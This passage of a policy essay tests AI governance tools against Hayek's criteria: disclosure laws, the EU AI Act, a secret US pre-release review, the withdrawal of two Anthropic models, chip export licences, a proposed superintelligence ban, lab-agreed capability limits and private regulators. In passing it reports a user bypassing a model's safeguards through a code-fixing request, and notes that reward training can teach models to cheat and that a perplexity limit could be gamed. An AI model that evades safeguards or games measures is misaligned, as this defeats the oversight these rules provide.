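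The essay accepts that AI can progress quickly without people in chess and mathematics, because the goal is easy to state and no knowledge is hidden. Parts of AI research are similar, such as raising a model's score on tests that a computer can grade. Finding out whether the model is useful to a particular hospital is more like running a shop, because it takes local knowledge. A company could therefore get very far ahead in research before its lack of local knowledge held it back. If AI did solve the knowledge problem, that lack would not hold the company back at all.

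*Cores and Seams*, an essay from June 2026, doubts that even an extremely intelligent AI could run an entire economy, but observes that planned organisations can become enormous. The East India Company at one point governed a fifth of humanity and had an army that rivalled Britain's. Competition did little to restrain it, because it held a legal monopoly on Britain's trade with Asia for most of its history. When the company ran short of money in the 1770s, the British government gave it a loan and began to supervise it.

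In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu considered private centralisation a deeper challenge to Hayek than AI socialism. He thought markets might stop leaving decisions to people with local knowledge if much of humanity got its information from the same model. He named Google and Microsoft as the leaders. Others have since joined them, so there is more competition than he feared, but a few companies still supply most of the strongest models. Acemoglu concluded that governments may have to regulate AI to keep knowledge and decisions decentralised.

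Accelerationists also fear concentrated power but expect regulation to concentrate it further. Both sides could be right about different rules. A costly licence might protect the largest companies, while a rule that let customers take their data to a rival would make it easier to leave those companies. In *AI and the upside-down world*, a reply to Sandbu, the Dutch pension investor APG worries about corporate and government power combining. It imagines one AI company that controls much of a country's production and works closely with the government, and asks how different that would be from central planning.

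Acemoglu also points out that ignorance was never the only danger of central planning. He writes that five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s because Stalin used what he knew to take as much grain as possible, not because he knew too little to calculate the right allocation. With powerful AI, Stalin would also have known which families were hiding grain.

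## Which ways of governing AI pass Hayek's tests?

Hayek wanted to bind rulers with general rules to keep them from misusing their power. Four questions summarize his tests for such rules. Did the government announce the rule beforehand, in general terms? Does the rule bind everyone alike? Does it limit how people make things, or does it control prices and quantities? How much must the authority know about particular people and firms to apply it?

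The table applies these questions to seven ways of governing AI. Governments have already adopted the first six, and the seventh is a bill before the US Congress.

| Instrument | General and announced? | Same for everyone? | Methods, or prices and quantities? | What must the authority know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tort and fraud law | General, but vague until courts apply it | Yes | Methods, through the duty to take care | Little beforehand; a lot about each case |
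| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (disclosure and incident reports) | Yes | Yes, among the largest developers | Neither; companies must report on their methods | What to ask for and how to check the answers |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Mostly, though officials interpret broad terms | Mostly, though officials can add models | Methods | Whether each company has reduced its risks enough |
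| Government access before release (order of 2 June 2026) | No; the threshold is secret | Unknown | On paper, neither; in practice, release dates and first customers | What each model can do and who should get it first |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models (12 June 2026) | No | No; it named one company | Who may use two products | How dangerous the models are and who depends on them |
| Chip export licences | Partly; thresholds are public, decisions are not | No; they depend on the buyer | Partly quantities | Who will use the chips, and for what |
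| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, but with a vague definition | Yes | Bans a product | Which systems count as superintelligent |

### Leaving it to the courts

Chisholm (2026) argues in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, that American law already covers most of what people fear from AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. Civil-rights law applies to hiring software, and companies may not use algorithms to fix prices. Chisholm's best example comes from Canada, where a tribunal found Air Canada negligent in 2024 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Legislators did not need to foresee such a case for the tribunal to reject the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

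Chisholm thinks thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than a legislature imagining future ones. This applies Hayek's argument about discovery to law, and it works well for harms like the one the airline caused. The passenger lost a few hundred dollars, knew whom to blame, and sued a company that could easily pay. But judges can learn only from the cases that reach them, and a company that caused a catastrophe could pay for only a fraction of the harm.

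Existing law also does less well on Hayek's test of predictability than one might expect. Negligence law requires "reasonable" care, and developers of a new kind of model can't be sure what that means until a court decides, usually after somebody has been harmed. Hayek criticized legislators for leaving officials to interpret words like that. Courts gradually make the word more precise through precedent, but the first developer to lose a case won't have had that guidance.

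Chisholm does leave room for new laws. Lawmakers who want a rule before anyone gets hurt should name the danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to that danger. A rule on models that could help someone make a pathogen might well pass this test, because the danger is specific and lawsuits would not be a strong enough deterrent.

### Making companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Its main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, whereas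 California usually gives them 15 days. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted such a law.

SB 53 lets each company decide how to make its models safe. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law does this because companies have much of the expertise, and that it lets public bodies check what they claim. One company might hire biologists to test whether its model can help make a pathogen, while another might remove the relevant papers from its training data. Each must publish its approach and follow it. The law therefore lets companies use their own knowledge, as Hayek wanted, and makes them share some of it.

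SB 53 is less general than it looks, because a legislator could easily name the few companies it covers. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek wrote that a law for a particular group is not arbitrary if people inside and outside the group both accept the distinction. SB 53 partly meets this condition, since Anthropic endorsed the bill but industry groups opposed it.

SB 53 also passes Hayek's tests partly because it requires so little. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill's sponsors gave up provisions on safety and liability after technology companies lobbied against them. Moses points out that California law sets no standard a frontier model must meet before release. A company could publish a weak framework and follow it exactly. GovAI defends the law on the grounds that it produces evidence for better rules later, whereas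 acting too early might entrench bad ones. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, provided lawmakers get enough warning of the worst dangers to use what they learn.

The European Union requires more. Since August 2025, companies offering new general-purpose models there have had to document them and summarise their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer then has to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

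These are mostly limits on methods, which Hayek thought were compatible with a market. But officials have to judge whether a company has reduced its risks enough, and they can add a model below the threshold to the list. A code of practice fills in some of the detail while letting companies choose many of their methods. Companies will be able to predict what the Commission wants if it explains its decisions and treats like cases alike. Otherwise, the law will work more like a series of commands.

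### Licensing without a licensing law

The American government took a different route with President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The scheme is voluntary, and under one clause the order does not authorise any licensing requirement.

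Hayek meant his tests for coercion, so they hardly apply to a voluntary scheme. But the Commerce Department used coercion on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

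According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Officials may have had evidence they could not share, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

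This was a command in Hayek's sense, and it shows how much knowledge a good command requires. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised businesses to search their sales platforms, coding tools and customer services for anything that sent requests to the two models, including through another company's software. Some businesses would have had to investigate to learn how much they depended on the models, so the Commerce Department could not have known this for all of them.

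Hayek would have let officials act at once in an emergency, but only if a court could review their decision. A letter without details gives a court little to examine. He would also have made the government compensate Anthropic.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. A company is not entirely free to refuse a request when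 a rival has just lost its two best products. OpenAI itself said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Hayek could accept a licence if anyone who met published conditions was sure to get it. The administration finished its framework by 1 August but showed it only to selected companies, so almost nobody can read the conditions. Stan reports that the administration mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from left and right have asked it to publish the framework (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system of approvals "almost vibes-based". In October, Conner still could not say which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so a small company about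 to train a model doesn't know whether to plan for a 30-day wait.

If the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models to pass it and criminals might learn what to try. This justifies keeping only the test questions secret. Similarly, learner drivers don't know which route the examiner will choose, but they can read the rules of the road and find out how to appeal.

Critics of the current system disagree about what should replace it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) describes the June order as a useful framework that should have been mandatory. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legally defined process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress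 to overrule the president. This proposal comes close to meeting Hayek's conditions for emergency powers.

Free-market writers are more worried about giving a government such power at all. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over a model's output. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer objects to a system that could punish companies the president dislikes. The left-leaning Center for American Progress has the same fear, and imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and refuses the Democrats.

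### Chips, and whether a ban is a plan

The United States publishes technical thresholds above which a chip needs an export licence for certain countries. Chipmakers can look these up, but officials decide on the applications. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from some chip sales in China in return for licences, though no published rule had set that figure. In November 2026 a new rule extended licensing to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To enforce it, officials must find out who rents chips from data centres around the world.

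Export licences for chips do badly on nearly all of Hayek's tests. But he was mainly concerned with how a government treats its own citizens, and export controls are meant to treat rival countries differently. The knowledge problem is still a reason to expect mistakes, because an official can't easily tell whether a Chinese customer is designing car parts or training a frontier model.

Sanders and Casar's bill, introduced in September 2026 and summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also stop all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

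In his City Journal article, Thierer gives both moratoria and nationalisation as examples of a planner's way of thinking. Hayek's own words give some support to the opposite view. He accepted bans on poisons, and in *The Road to Serfdom* he wanted people to be free to make and sell anything "that may be produced or sold at all", which implies that a law may rule some things out. A uniform ban is as general in form as a ban on white phosphorus, and it doesn't require any official to decide which firm gets what or which product customers need.

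Thierer's side has a better argument than the one about planning. If a government bans the most capable AI, there may be no substitute, and nobody will find out what people could have done with it. The ban on phosphorus matches was different because people could still light a fire with other matches. Hayek's presumption against rules that cause large hidden losses applies fully here. A ban can be a general rule and still be bad, and whether this ban is bad depends on how likely superintelligent AI is to cause a catastrophe.

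The bill's definition of superintelligence is also a problem. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason magazine argued in November that this would criminalise AI that people already use. Developers could not be sure in advance what was legal, so officials would end up deciding case by case. No one could predict when the pause would end either, because that depends on when the agency is ready.

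A ban on training any model with more than a published amount of computing power would be easier to predict. Like a height limit for buildings, it would restrict each model but let a firm train as many as it likes. If the government limited the industry's total computing power instead, somebody would have to divide it among the firms, unless the government auctioned it. Hayek's objection to controlling quantities therefore applies much more to the industry-wide limit than to the limit on each model.

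### Limits that companies agree among themselves

AI companies could also set limits without waiting for a government. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as the measure (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

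Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the two words that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their geometric average is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, and the perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. The model did as well as if it had chosen at random among four words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the labs could agree not to go below a certain figure on a chosen set of texts.

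Such a limit would be the same number for every company that signed up, and would leave each free to choose its methods. But four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. He also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

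A perplexity limit would not distinguish between two models that predict text equally well, even if one had also spent months practising how to break into computers. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model by training it with rewards, which can also teach a model to cheat. Hayek's Nobel lecture criticised economists for concentrating on what they could measure, and a perplexity limit might repeat that mistake.

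Agreements between competitors also raise a legal problem. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal one but wanted regulators to give guidance.

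Suppose two labs each plan to release a better model in March to win the other's customers. If they agree to wait until September, neither loses customers to the other and both can spend less on competing. Their customers keep paying the same price for older models. The labs might use the six months for safety tests or just to save money, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek warned that the movement for planning would lead first to industries that plan for themselves and leave consumers at their mercy. The state would then have to control these monopolies in more and more detail. He also explained why agreement within an industry proves little. When employers and workers agree to restrict output, they can easily divide the gains fairly, because the loss falls on millions of people who had no part in the agreement.

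The comparison isn't exact, since those millions might also be safer if the labs slowed down. But Hayek's point about who takes part still holds. If a limit is worth having, his reasoning favours having a legislature enact it for everyone, including newcomers and companies that would never have signed an agreement. Companies that merely obeyed such a law would also face much less risk of antitrust suits.

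### Regulators that compete

Some proposals would use competition to discover better ways of regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. One regulator might employ hackers to attack its clients' models, while another might monitor its clients' computers all day. If hiring hackers uncovered more problems at a lower cost, other regulators would do the same. The government would check the results and take away the licences of regulators that failed.

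Companies might hire the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent such leniency by measuring outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes.

Judging a regulator by its record would be much harder for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government wants each company's yearly risk to stay below 1 in 1,000, but a lenient regulator lets each of its five clients run a risk of 1 in 100. There is still a 95 per cent chance that none of the five has a catastrophe in a given year, so the regulator's record will probably look perfect. The government would have to judge the regulator by near misses and test results, and would need its own experts to interpret them.

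Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could ask a licensed private body to certify them. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse of AI. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that did its job badly.

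A company will accept such an offer only if the protection is worth more than it costs. The $500 billion company in the earlier example faced only $0.5 billion of expected liability for a catastrophe, so it would spend no more than that to remove the liability. If a private body required the $1 billion safety measure, the company would go without the certificate, unless it also wanted protection from more ordinary lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version avoids this problem but leaves companies less freedom to stay out of a bad system.

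California has begun to try something similar. According to Moses, under a law known as SB 813 the state will approve independent organisations to carry out voluntary audits of AI companies. If somebody sues a company, the court may consider its audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case, so companies get less protection than Ball proposed. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification, which would bring California closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan.

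### Toner's case for dynamism

Toner judges such proposals by Postrel's contrast between open-ended experiment, or "dynamism", and control, or "stasis". Postrel thinks good rules let people act on their own knowledge and combine simple things in many ways. They also protect criticism and competition, let people make lasting commitments, and provide a framework in which people can set narrower, competing rules of their own.

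Toner thinks disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside audits fit this description well. Disclosure gives people more knowledge to act on, and audits make a company's promises easier to believe. She puts the licensing of frontier models, which many people in AI safety favoured in 2023, on the side of stasis. That August she helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, and the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least at the time. She also criticises the common assumption in AI safety that fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be better.

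Thierer could agree with most of this. Toner disagrees with him about what threatens dynamism. If AI kills people or takes power from them, they can no longer experiment, however many inventions the machines produce. She also wouldn't call it dynamism if a few rich companies did all the inventing and most people could not take part. Someone who values open-ended experiment therefore has a reason to want some safety rules. Toner values open models in general, but she would accept some delay before companies release frontier models that anyone can download.

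Toner says she doesn't have a full solution. Postrel's rules help compare a disclosure law with a licensing agency, but a legislature can't use them to decide how long a delay should be or how much danger justifies one.

### Capture and discretion

Opponents of regulation often warn that the largest companies will capture it and use it against smaller rivals. Chisholm gives the example of drones, which American operators have to keep in sight unless they get a waiver. Amazon and Alphabet can more easily afford to apply for one than a start-up can. He adds that regulators may prefer a few large companies because they are easier to supervise.

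A revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 is a partial answer. If complying with a law cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it, but a company with $10 million would spend half. The threshold exempts the smaller company from the law's main duties. However, a small company can also build a dangerous model, and it would be exempt from those duties too.

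Chisholm's example is also more relevant to waivers than to rules. A company gains more from courting officials if they can make exceptions for it. The framework that only selected companies have seen is a clearer case of this than SB 53, which anyone can read. Companies can capture general rules too, but mostly by weakening them for everybody, as happened with SB 53.

Even a company that asks for regulation can't count on controlling it. On 10 June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, but two days after Amodei's call the government blocked Anthropic's models.

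Defenders of official discretion reply that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Some would exempt a licensing agency from the usual administrative procedures so that it could keep up. They are right that no legislature can list every dangerous ability in advance. But a law can let officials act quickly and still limit how long their orders last. For example, it could let an agency stop a release for two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Under such a law, the government would have had to justify its order against Anthropic to a judge by 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.
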